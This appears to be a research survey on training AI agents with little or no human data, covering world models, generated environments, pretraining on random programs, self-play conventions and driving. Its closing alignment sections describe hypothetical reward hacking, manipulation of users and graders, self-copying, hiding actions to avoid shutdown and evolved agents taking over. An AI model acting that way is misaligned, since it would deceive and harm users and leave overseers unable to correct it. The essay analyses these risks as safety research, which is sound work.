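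The easier controls don't fully explain Dreamer's success, since other learning algorithms Hafner and colleagues tested with them got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. The two projects show that finding diamonds in the simplified game doesn't require 70,000 hours of human video, but they leave open whether an agent such as Dreamer could find them without that video while using VPT's mouse and keyboard.

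*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, a later version that went back to learning from human play. It learned to get diamonds without playing the real game during training. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of people playing, with their actions recorded, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent first imitated those players, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the model.

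| | VPT | Dreamer | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,500 hours with recorded actions |
| Agent's own play in the real game | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames | 10⁸ steps | None |
| Controls | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Source of reward | Items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | 12 items, ending with a diamond | Reward functions learned from data about the human games |
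| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of games | Every trained agent found a diamond | Diamonds |

The results for VPT and Dreamer measure different things, because an agent that finds one diamond during training may still fail in most games.

Learned simulators such as Dreamer 4's could reduce the work of building environments, since nobody has to program the physics. But a model can learn only about events in its data. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who had found iron, built furnaces and dug down to the diamonds. Recordings of a random player would contain very little mining. The original Dreamer avoided this problem by updating its model as it got better at the game, but it had to play the real game to do so.

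### Where the process stalls

A generator can keep producing new environments without producing new kinds of problem. POET could widen a gap or raise a stump, but it could not create a door, a lake or a game of chess, because the numbers describing its courses could not represent them. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges this limit and adds that researchers had no general measure of open-ended progress.

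XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks are less varied than the number suggests. A combination lock with 40 ten-digit dials also has 10⁴⁰ settings, but learning to open it is a single skill. The AdA team found that training on a larger pool of tasks improved its agents, but that enlarging the network could help less when the tasks were too simple.

Clune would like a generator that could produce any possible environment. As a first step, he and his colleagues built networks that generate training data for other networks. One produced images for teaching a student network to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the student learned to read real digits four times faster than with real training examples. The method still depended on human data, because the team improved the generator by testing its students on real digits. A generator that can produce anything will mostly produce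 useless environments, and Clune concedes that searching through them may be impractical. He suggests restricting the generator to worlds with realistic physics, which would be another human contribution.

Even rejecting useless candidates takes computation. In XLand, testing one candidate task took 20 attempts of 900 steps, a total of 18,000. If one candidate in a thousand were suitable, finding it would take 18 million steps. Each XLand agent processed 50,000 steps per second, so this would take six minutes. In a world that took a thousand times as long to simulate, finding each new task would take about four days, before any training on it.

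The hardest part may be saying which tasks are worth inventing. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still have no rigorous definition of open-endedness. Learning progress is a poor substitute, because an agent could make steady progress for years by memorising ever longer lists of random digits. Each list would be new, learnable and slightly harder than the last. Clune has no firm answer to how a generator could favour problems that matter in our world. He also warns that the wrong incentives could do harm. For example, a world built on ruthless competition might reward deception and so produce agents that deceive.

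### Asking a language model what is interesting

Clune suggested giving the generator access to the internet so that it could make tasks from videos and textbooks. Researchers have since done something similar with language models, which have already learned from much of that material.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), language models write new environments as computer programs, and agents trained in them do better on a benchmark where standard training fails. The agents in *PlayTrain* (2026) learn from JavaScript games that a language model wrote. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses models that can interpret images both to examine how agents behave and to help plan their training.

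These methods deal with two of the obstacles at once. A program can represent doors, lakes and chess, and a language model can classify a list of random digits as dull. But the model can do this because it was trained on what people wrote about games, puzzles and work. An agent trained this way may never see a human example, but human examples still influenced which tasks it was trained on. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a system could invent a useful curriculum without human knowledge. Better evidence would come from giving a language model and a generator that makes random changes the same amount of computation, and comparing the agents they produce.

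Some recent systems don't rely on a language model. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an expert builds the first environment, and the system then generates variants of it and searches for a useful set. Some of the environments were inadequate for training on their own but effective together, which supports POET's lesson about variety. However, the expert's design still determines what can vary.

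Researchers are also trying to have one model both build the environments and learn from them. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer by typing commands, promises future results from such a model. If that model kept improving, it would show that people don't have to keep supplying the tasks. But if it had first learned from human text, as today's language models do, the experiment couldn't show that the process would have started without people.

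## Training sequence models on data no human produced

A language model learns by predicting what people wrote. Several research groups have replaced the writing with the output of computer programs, then tested the trained model on real text, images or music that wasn't in its training data. If its predictions on the real data improve during training, it must have learned something from the programs' output that also holds for the real data. The training contains no human text, so it avoids the problem with tasks invented by a language model.

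In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) uses the story of the monkey at a typewriter to explain why a model might learn anything from the output of random programs. A monkey at a typewriter must type every character of Shakespeare correctly, but a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints the plays. Because the plays contain patterns, that program can be shorter than they are, and so more likely to be typed by chance. Random programs therefore produce patterned sequences far more often than random typing does.

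Some of these patterns carry over to other data. A character common near the start of a sequence will probably be common near the end, whether the sequence is English prose or computer code. A model trained on many random sources should learn regularities like this and forget the peculiarities of each source.

One objection is that running a program can't add information, since anyone with the program and unlimited time could work out its output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) replies that learners have limited time, and proposes epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Cowsik and colleagues give AlphaZero as an example. The program that trained it was short, but its network stored far more information than the program contained, because it kept the results of a huge amount of computation.

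### From random programs to real text

Solomonoff's prior describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate it. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and had the networks predict the output. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers trained this way also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

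The team didn't test the networks on natural data. They also warned that random programs may rarely resemble the tasks people care about, whereas text suits human purposes because people wrote it.

Bloem extended this work to predicting real text. To make training data, he passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, then passed some of the results through further random networks so that patterns built up. A transformer trained on about 20 million of these sequences could predict Wikipedia, a German book and program code much better than chance. It also beat a simple model that counts which characters have followed the last few, and larger transformers did better still. But on most of Bloem's artificial tests, the transformer did no better than the counting model. It never mastered a sequence in which every six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse.

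Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, offer a theoretical reason for such uneven results. Suppose a model's average loss on random programs is only η bits above the ideal. Its extra error, averaged over all the programs, is then of order η too. But on a single source whose shortest program has K bits, the extra error can reach the order of

η × 2ᴷ

With η at 0.001 and K at 30, that is about a million, summed over the whole sequence. This is a worst case, and trained models may usually do much better, but it shows that a model can be nearly perfect on average and still fail on complicated sources, which random programs rarely produce. Li and Teng also prove that the guarantee improves if the training data gives more weight to the sources that will matter later, though someone or something has to choose that weighting.

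### A generator that learns which programs to write

In a method Cowsik and colleagues published in September 2026, a generator network writes programs and a learner network predicts their output one byte at a time. Both are transformers that start from random parameters. Other methods described as using "zero data" begin with a trained language model, so they start with whatever it learned from people.

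The programs run on a simple machine with a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Eight instructions move between cells, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, read a random byte or output the current cell's value. For example, the program +[.++] adds one to a cell holding 0, then keeps outputting the value and adding two, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched loop brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps, so even an untrained generator produces usable programs. With unlimited time and memory, the language could express any computable process.

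The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for output that the learner found hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and teach the learner nothing, so the generator could earn high rewards just by adding noise.

They instead reward programs that continue what the learner has already been learning. The reward compares the gradient from each program's output, meaning the correction it would make to the learner's parameters, with how those parameters have actually changed since the halfway point of training so far:

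r = | g · (P ⊙ Δθ) |

Here g is the gradient, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and P rescales each parameter's change as the training algorithm does. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and the dot means doing the same and then adding up the results.

Suppose a learner has two parameters, which have changed by 0.3 and 0.01, and ignore P. A program with a gradient of (2, 0) scores 0.6. One with an equally large gradient of (0, 2) scores only 0.02, because the second parameter has hardly changed. A program the learner has nearly mastered might have a gradient of (0.01, 0.01), which scores about 0.003. Random bytes should also score low, because they push the parameters in inconsistent directions that mostly cancel out.

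One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a batch of new programs. The system adds some older programs, along with slightly altered copies of ones that earned high rewards.
2. The machine runs each program with fresh random input and records its output.
3. The learner predicts the output byte by byte and adjusts its parameters once to reduce its errors.
4. The system calculates each program's reward from the learner's gradient.
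5. The generator adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded programs more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from choosing instructions at random.

The altered copies come from an archive of programs sorted by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, which stops one kind of program from crowding out the rest.

### How well the learner predicts real data

If a model assigns probability p to the correct next byte, its loss on that byte is −log₂ p bits. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits. The table shows the average loss for groups of four learners, each with a million parameters. In the middle column, the system shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so the generator had no information about which ones had earned them.

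| Test data | Random programs, no generator | Self-play with shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C program code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech recordings | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A loss of 5.34 bits per byte on text is like choosing evenly among 40 possible bytes, compared with 215 for the learner trained on random programs. This is a large improvement for a model trained on no text. Still, even predicting from English character frequencies alone would bring the loss below five bits. Large language models trained on text reach less than one bit per byte of English, but they are also thousands of times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

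With shuffled rewards, the method still achieved about three-quarters of its improvement over random programs on text, but little more than a third on photographs. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than rewarding the right programs. The archive is a likely source, because it favours variety whatever the rewards are.

Larger learners and longer training gave better predictions. Cowsik and colleagues found that the lowest loss for a given amount of computation C followed a power law,

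L(C) = E + A × C⁻ᵇ

where E is a floor that more computation can't lower. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values for models trained on text run from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to between a tenth and a fifth.

These runs used little compute. The largest learner had 24.4 million parameters and trained on up to 34 billion bytes, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual 6NT estimate. That is a hundred-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. If the trend for text continued to Grok 4's scale, the loss above the floor would fall by about 90 per cent, but the floor would remain. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds at that scale.

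Learning which programs to write clearly helped. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly with added computation. The generator also found programs for Fibonacci-type sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by round 512. Random sampling found none in 164 million programs, so at 1,024 new programs per round it would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds, and possibly far more.

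To check whether the generator kept improving, the team trained new learners on programs from different stages of its training. Programs from later stages contained more learnable structure, as measured by epiplexity, and the learners trained on them were better at predicting text, audio and images.

A simpler method did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. The team trained learners on sequences from small random grammars, which are sets of rules for building phrases inside other phrases. The grammars contain no examples of language, but they contain a human idea about how languages work, and that idea helped more on text than the generator's search did.

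Self-play did better at in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. The learner was almost perfectly accurate at reversing strings, tracking a stack of items and looking up pairs it had just seen. It also learned to add two numbers. After about four examples it got the lower half of each answer's binary digits right, and after eight it began to get the upper half right. Learners trained on the grammars did well only at looking up pairs, and those trained on random programs showed little in-context learning.

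People still influenced the results. The team chose the learning rates, batch size and penalty strength by checking losses on web text and human DNA, so those two tests were not completely blind. They also tried several rewards before picking one, and gave the machine ten shorthand instructions for patterns that human programmers often use. The random programs could use the same instructions, so the shorthand doesn't explain the generator's advantage over them.

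### Abstract data as a warm-up

Other researchers train models briefly on artificial data before training them on text, which lets them test the value of that data in larger models. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) began with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. A model with a billion parameters then needed a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss on text as a model trained without this first stage.

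Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on a small amount of output from simple procedures such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. The models then needed only 55 per cent as much ordinary text to reach the same loss, 67 per cent as much code and 86 per cent as much informal mathematics. In a separate test, training small models on nested brackets raised their accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10 to 98 per cent. The benefits on such tests vanished when the team shuffled the symbols within the artificial sequences, so the order of the symbols must have mattered, not just how often each one appeared.

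In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of coloured cells that change step by step according to a random rule. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps. After 164 million tokens of this data, models with up to three billion parameters learned from text up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the grids helped more than training first on ten times as much ordinary text.

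The gains in final ability were smaller. Perplexity, a measure of how many options a model is effectively choosing between, fell by up to 6 per cent in the main experiments, equivalent to less than a tenth of a bit per token. With 32 attempts at each problem on a school mathematics test, the share the model solved rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. These models still gained nearly all their knowledge of language from text.

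Cowsik and colleagues also tried self-play as a warm-up. Their largest learner then needed 320 million bytes of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. They left self-play itself out of the comparison, on the grounds that one trained learner can serve many purposes. Self-play used up to 34 billion bytes. Counting bytes alone, the learner would have to save as much as it did on audio about 200 times to make up for that many.

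### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns into universal structure and contingent information. Universal structure means regularities that many sources share, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy, while contingent information means facts about one world or dataset. A model trained only on random programs can learn that a repeated phrase will probably continue as it did before, but not which city is the capital of France.

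They turn this distinction into a formula by splitting one term of a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ

N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants, and C no longer stands for computation. During self-play, only D_u grows. D_c stays fixed, so its term adds a constant to the floor. If D_u grows as a power of the training time T, the last term also shrinks as a power of T, which gives the kind of curve the team observed.

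Training on real text increases both quantities. The term that shrinks more slowly eventually determines how fast the total loss falls. The exponents for self-play were similar to published ones for ordinary training, so Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that much of the benefit of more text may come from universal structure.

The broad distinction has good support. Models improved on text without training on any, and models over a hundred times larger benefited similarly in the warm-up experiments. The narrowing gap at the end of training also fits, since real data contains universal structure too, and a model that started without it would gradually learn it.

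The formula itself has much weaker support. Nobody has measured D_c or D_u separately, and the power law in the results follows from assuming that D_u grows as a power law. Taken literally, the formula gives a model with no contingent information an infinite loss. It must therefore count what the model picks up from the bytes it has just read, which makes the boundary between the two kinds less clear.

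The exponents also match only loosely. For DNA, self-play gave 0.435, while published values range from 0.01 to 0.06. The same photographs gave 0.066 when the red, green and blue values of each pixel were next to each other, and 0.145 when all the red values came first. Reordering the bytes more than doubled the exponent without changing the information in the pictures, so the exponent is poor evidence about what kind of knowledge a model lacks.

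A better test would vary the amounts of self-play and real text independently and check whether their effects add up as the formula predicts. Some of the improvement may also come from skills that are universal but much simpler than reasoning. For example, the DNA data uses only eight symbols, so a model can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 just by learning which symbols occur.

### Mathematics from axioms alone

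Mathematics should suit this approach, because theorems follow from axioms and don't depend on facts about a particular place or people. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an agent that invents its own conjectures and tries to prove them. It starts with a randomly initialized transformer and the axioms of one field, either logic, arithmetic or group theory (the study of operations that can be undone). The transformer can choose only symbols that could continue a valid statement, so even its first conjectures are well formed. Minimo then looks for proofs with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero.

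Minimo is trained to propose conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove. Difficulty works better as a goal here than it did for predicting bytes, because a conjecture counts only if the agent finds a proof, which rules out pure noise. At first the agent could prove only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures, so the team also trained it on data from failed proof attempts. For example, an agent trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 might derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. The system then trains on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. One search could provide hundreds of new true statements this way. Without them, the agent soon settled into proposing easy conjectures.

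Over five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo's longest proof in group theory grew from four steps to nine. Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen and it had never trained on, including 35 from a logic textbook and ten from a game that teaches formal proof. Only the final version proved that adding one to n before adding m gives the same result as adding one afterwards. The proof requires induction, which means showing that a statement holds for zero and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

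But Minimo made its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. Its hardest conjecture in group theory was a long-winded way of multiplying by the identity element, which changes nothing. It also started every proof from the axioms, because it couldn't save a theorem and use it later. Proofs that can't use earlier theorems can be exponentially longer, so search soon fails to find them.

The system would need a way to tell which theorems are worth saving, since it already slows down badly when it has many statements to choose from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that an agent can learn to solve a maze if it is rewarded for each new place it reaches, but that this doesn't work in mathematics, where only some new results are interesting. Human mathematicians judge which results are interesting partly by what others are trying to prove, and the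 axioms contain no information about that.

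## What search alone cannot supply: conventions, local facts and human goals

A newcomer cannot calculate from logic or physics which side of the road a country drives on. People keep left in Britain and right in France, and both rules work equally well. Cowsik and colleagues would class this as contingent information, which a learner can get only through contact with the place it concerns.

A robot could map a coastline or test the local stone without help from people. But a convention exists only in what a community does, so an agent can learn it only by watching the community's members or reading something they wrote.

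### A game with two solutions

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. Each driver keeps left or right, and both get 1 point if they pass safely or −1 if they crash.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1 each | −1 each |
| You keep right | −1 each | 1 each |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither driver could do better by changing alone. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

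Self-play will find one of these conventions, but chance decides which. Suppose an untrained agent keeps right with probability q. Against a copy of itself, keeping right earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points, and keeping left earns 1 − 2q. If q is 0.51, keeping right earns 0.02 and keeping left earns −0.02. Training therefore makes the agent keep right slightly more often, which increases the reward for keeping right, until the agent always does so. An agent that started at 0.49 would end up always keeping left. Each agent gets a perfect score against its own copy, but the two crash every time they meet.

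An agent can't work out which side of the road to drive on by searching more, because any argument for keeping right is equally an argument for keeping left. It can settle the question by looking at the local traffic, which provides only one bit of information. But if a community has 20 independent conventions of this kind, an agent that trained alone will match about ten of them on average, and all 20 about once in a million tries.

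Strangers can sometimes coordinate without contact if one option stands out. Suppose two people who can't communicate must each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers look identical and give 1 point, while the tenth has a label and gives 0.9. Choosing at random among the nine scores 0.11 on average, so a sensible pair will both choose the labelled lever and get 0.9. Ordinary self-play tends to settle on one of the nine, because that scores best when an agent's partner is a copy of itself.

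Go and chess don't have this problem. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random, playing each option a third of the time, breaks even on average against anybody. AlphaZero could therefore learn by playing copies of itself and still beat opponents it had never played.

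### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play the cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. Good players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. A hint that a card is red might mean "play it now" or "keep it for later", depending on what the group has agreed.

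In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues measured the effect of these private codes by training agents with the same method but different random starts. Each agent scored about 24 points with its own copies, but only about 2.5 when paired with an agent from another run. They then shuffled the colours differently for each partner during training, so that the agents couldn't build codes around particular colours. This raised the score between agents from different runs to about 15, and a further change to the training raised it to 22.

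That improvement required no human games, so some of the apparent need for human data is a need to avoid arbitrary codes. But the researchers had to tell the system that colours were interchangeable, and the method gave an agent no way to learn which codes human players use.

In the board game Diplomacy, learning from scratch worked better with two players than with seven. Players write their orders in secret and often need a rival's support to advance. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained agents from scratch on a version without conversation. In a two-player variant, the agents became stronger than the best human players. In the full seven-player game, an agent trained the same way did poorly among agents that had learned from human games. With seven players, unlike with two, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player if the others follow a different equilibrium. A newcomer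 whose moves its neighbours can't interpret will find it hard to gain allies.

The same group later trained agents by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In a tournament with 62 people, two of these agents ranked first and third. The agents still learned mostly from their own games, but the penalty kept them near the equilibrium that people use.

### Languages that machines invent

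Words are conventions too. If two agents must name ten objects with ten symbols, any one-to-one matching of symbols to objects works equally well, as long as both agents use it. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, such matchings, so two pairs of agents trained separately will almost never choose the same one.

The languages that neural networks develop also differ systematically from human ones. People everywhere tend to use short words for common things. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks rewarded only for being understood gave the most frequent items the longest messages, because long messages were easier for the listening network to tell apart and the speaking network wasn't penalised for length. When the researchers added such a penalty, the networks developed shorter codes.

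The symbols that networks invent can also have strange meanings. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that networks trained to communicate about photographs could also communicate about images of random noise. The networks' symbols probably described low-level patterns in the pixels rather than things such as dogs or chairs. By contrast, the deaf children in Nicaragua invented a language that other people can learn, quite possibly because they had human bodies and needed to talk about the same things as everyone else.

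### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers have their own destinations, but they must follow shared conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human driving data an agent needs to fit in with human traffic.

The simulator recreates nine-second scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, each with up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. During training, copies of one small network controlled all of them. Each copy got 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward included nothing about speed, lanes or who should give way. The network trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

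For the versions with human data, the team first trained a separate network, the anchor, to imitate a sample of recorded driving. They then trained a new agent by self-play from random parameters, with a penalty for acting differently from the anchor:

loss = self-play loss + λ × Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor would take action a, π(a) is the agent's probability of taking it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program averages the sum over the situations the agent encounters. Suppose the anchor gives way at a junction 80 per cent of the time. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 1.36 for an agent that gives way 10 per cent of the time and 0.03 for one that gives way 70 per cent of the time. Small departures from human behaviour therefore incur little penalty, and an agent can make them whenever they prevent a crash.

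The team tested each agent on 10,000 new scenes in which it drove one car and everyone else followed their recorded paths. The recorded cars couldn't react and sometimes ran into the agent from behind, so the team separately counted the collisions the agent caused. The table also gives results for SMART, a system that learns mainly by imitation.

| Method and amount of human driving | Scenes completed safely | Collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Collisions among its own copies |
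|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, none | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART, 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the collisions the agent caused by two-thirds. At ten decisions per second, that is 18,000 human decisions, or about one for every million simulated steps. Three hours helped slightly more, and 30 hours made little further difference. SMART used 2,500 times as much human driving data as the half-hour agent and caused collisions at more than twice the rate.

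However, the share of scenes completed safely hardly changed, from 96.7 per cent with no human driving to 96.8 per cent with half an hour, because the agent hit fewer cars but left the road more than twice as often. With only ten minutes, the agent did worse overall than with none, probably because the driving covered too few situations for the anchor to be a good guide.

Human data had a clearer effect on how the agents drove. Without it, they went very fast, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average. Agents anchored to human data kept their distance and gave way at junctions, and took 6.4 seconds. Human data also reduced the share of agent-caused collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

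Some of this improvement has little to do with conventions. The agents hurried because the training method gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones, and a designer could have added a reward for driving slowly. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, produced cautious, natural driving with no human demonstrations, but its designers had to tune nine reward terms. Half an hour of recordings had a similar effect, so human knowledge entered through the examples instead of the reward.

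Even the agent that saw no human driving had some help from people. The road maps, destinations and starting positions came from Waymo's recordings, so cars began each scene on the correct side of the road, facing the right way. An agent that had to invent traffic from an empty map might have settled on much stranger habits and would have needed more human data to correct them.

The test was also easier than real traffic. On the 200 hardest scenes, agents with an anchor caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues haven't tested them on real roads, where other drivers would respond to the agents' actions.

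### Knowing what people want

An agent can learn what people do by watching them without gaining any reason to care about them. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of seeing a man queueing for ice cream. An observer learns that he wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it. Most people would also feel that they ought to queue, because humans have an innate wish to fit in. An agent without that wish would learn only the facts, and would jump the queue if that got it ice cream sooner.

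Language models avoid part of this problem through pretraining. Training on human text makes a model more likely to write what people write, so it picks up human manners and attitudes along with the facts. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence that a friendly language model isn't hiding hostile intentions. Friendliness would be much weaker evidence in an agent that learns only from rewards, because such an agent hasn't learned to imitate people.

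A system that learns from scratch has no reason to think in a language people can read. Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They acknowledge that this could make the agents harder to interpret. MuZero already plans with lists of numbers that people can't read, although they can still check its moves in a board game.

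### Rewards from measured consequences

Designers therefore need some other way to give such an agent goals that people would approve of. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines measurements of the world according to what the user asks for. For someone learning Spanish, the reward might be their exam results.

A neural network would choose the combination of measurements and learn from the user's satisfaction. The agent would practise constantly to improve those measurements, while occasional feedback from the user would change which ones counted. As in the driving study, a small amount of human data would guide a large amount of independent practice.

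For example, a fitness reward might start as

reward = 0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8)

The agent receives a reward of 0.74 when a user walks 6,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours. If the user complains of sore feet, the system could put less weight on steps and more on sleep.

Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience could make agents safer in some respects than fixed systems. An agent told to make paperclips could notice that people were becoming worried, and its reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments also take time, which might slow down an AI trying to improve itself. They concede that agents acting independently for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

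### Whether feedback would be enough

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks this plan would fail. The reward is based on steps registered by a tracker, so the agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registered 60,000 steps a day, the reward in the example would rise from 0.74 to 3.44 without the user exercising. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise, or threaten whoever marks the Spanish exam.

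User feedback is also a measurement, so the agent could manipulate it. It might pressure the user into giving good ratings, or produce signs of happiness in someone who wasn't happy. Byrnes imagines a system that can combine 100 different measurements. If every combination would lead to dangerous behaviour when maximised, a clever method for choosing one doesn't help.

Even a perfect reward might not give an agent the intended goal. An agent plans using a learned estimate of how good an outcome would be, and that estimate can be wrong in situations it has never met. People, too, can choose against what their brains would reward. Many avoid trying an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, and some people with alcoholism take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward. An agent might similarly decide to alter its reward or copy itself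 to another computer, and it would then be too late for training to correct the mistake.

Developers currently handle such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, and to produce impressive and profitable systems. It would stop working once an agent could predict that it might be switched off, and could hide what it was doing to prevent that.

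In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research. He still thinks an agent that understood people's distress, and had their well-being as its overall goal, would adapt before doing serious harm. His argument assumes the hardest part is solved, since nobody knows how to write a reward that reliably produces that goal.

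Sutton has questioned whether people should fear AI systems that don't yet exist. But he and Silver predict in detail what those systems will be able to do, and people can reason about the systems' goals in the same way.

A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may be unable to make agents very capable until they stop them from exploiting their rewards. If so, developers would solve the problem in time. This is plausible for cheating that makes an agent useless, such as shaking a step tracker. It is less convincing for an agent that does excellent work as long as it can't gain by doing otherwise, because its developers would have no commercial reason to notice the problem.

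Another option is to have a language model judge whether the agent did what the user meant. This would address a difficulty Byrnes raises in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that programmers write reward functions in code, where a phrase such as "without upsetting anyone" has no ready meaning. But it would also bring human text back into the system, and a capable agent might still find actions that the judge wrongly approves.

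The penalty used in the driving study could also help by keeping an agent close to what people would do. But people can only demonstrate what they know how to do, so a strong penalty would prevent the agent from finding strategies that no human has thought of, and finding those is the main reason to learn from experience. With a weak penalty, the agent could find new strategies but would not learn from the penalty which of them people would find acceptable.

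Byrnes makes a good case that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved. His prediction that such agents would be indifferent to whether people lived or died is harder to assess, because nobody has built one. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because something in the brain's reward system makes most people care about others, and designers might be able to copy it if they understood how it worked.

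### Evolving human-like values

Human values came from evolution and culture, so another idea is to repeat that process. The essay *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* considers this as a fallback if direct methods of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) fail. Researchers would identify the features of human history that shaped our values, perhaps including lasting bonds between couples and the ability to work out what others are thinking. They would build a simulated world with those features and let social agents evolve in it. Towards the end, they could breed the agents for cooperation and concern for outsiders, much as people bred dogs from wolves.

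The essay gives the idea less than a 20 per cent chance of being good. The final stage is alarming because the evolved agents would leave the simulation and take control of the Earth before anyone built something worse. The plan therefore depends entirely on the agents having good enough values.

Those values might depend on accidents that nobody could identify or reproduce. The essay includes a guess that fewer than 100 features might be enough to keep half of what people care about, but no way to check it. Real people, with all of human history behind them, also disagree about basic questions and do each other great harm. One commenter points out that values differ even between people from very similar cultures, for example over whether simulated minds matter morally.

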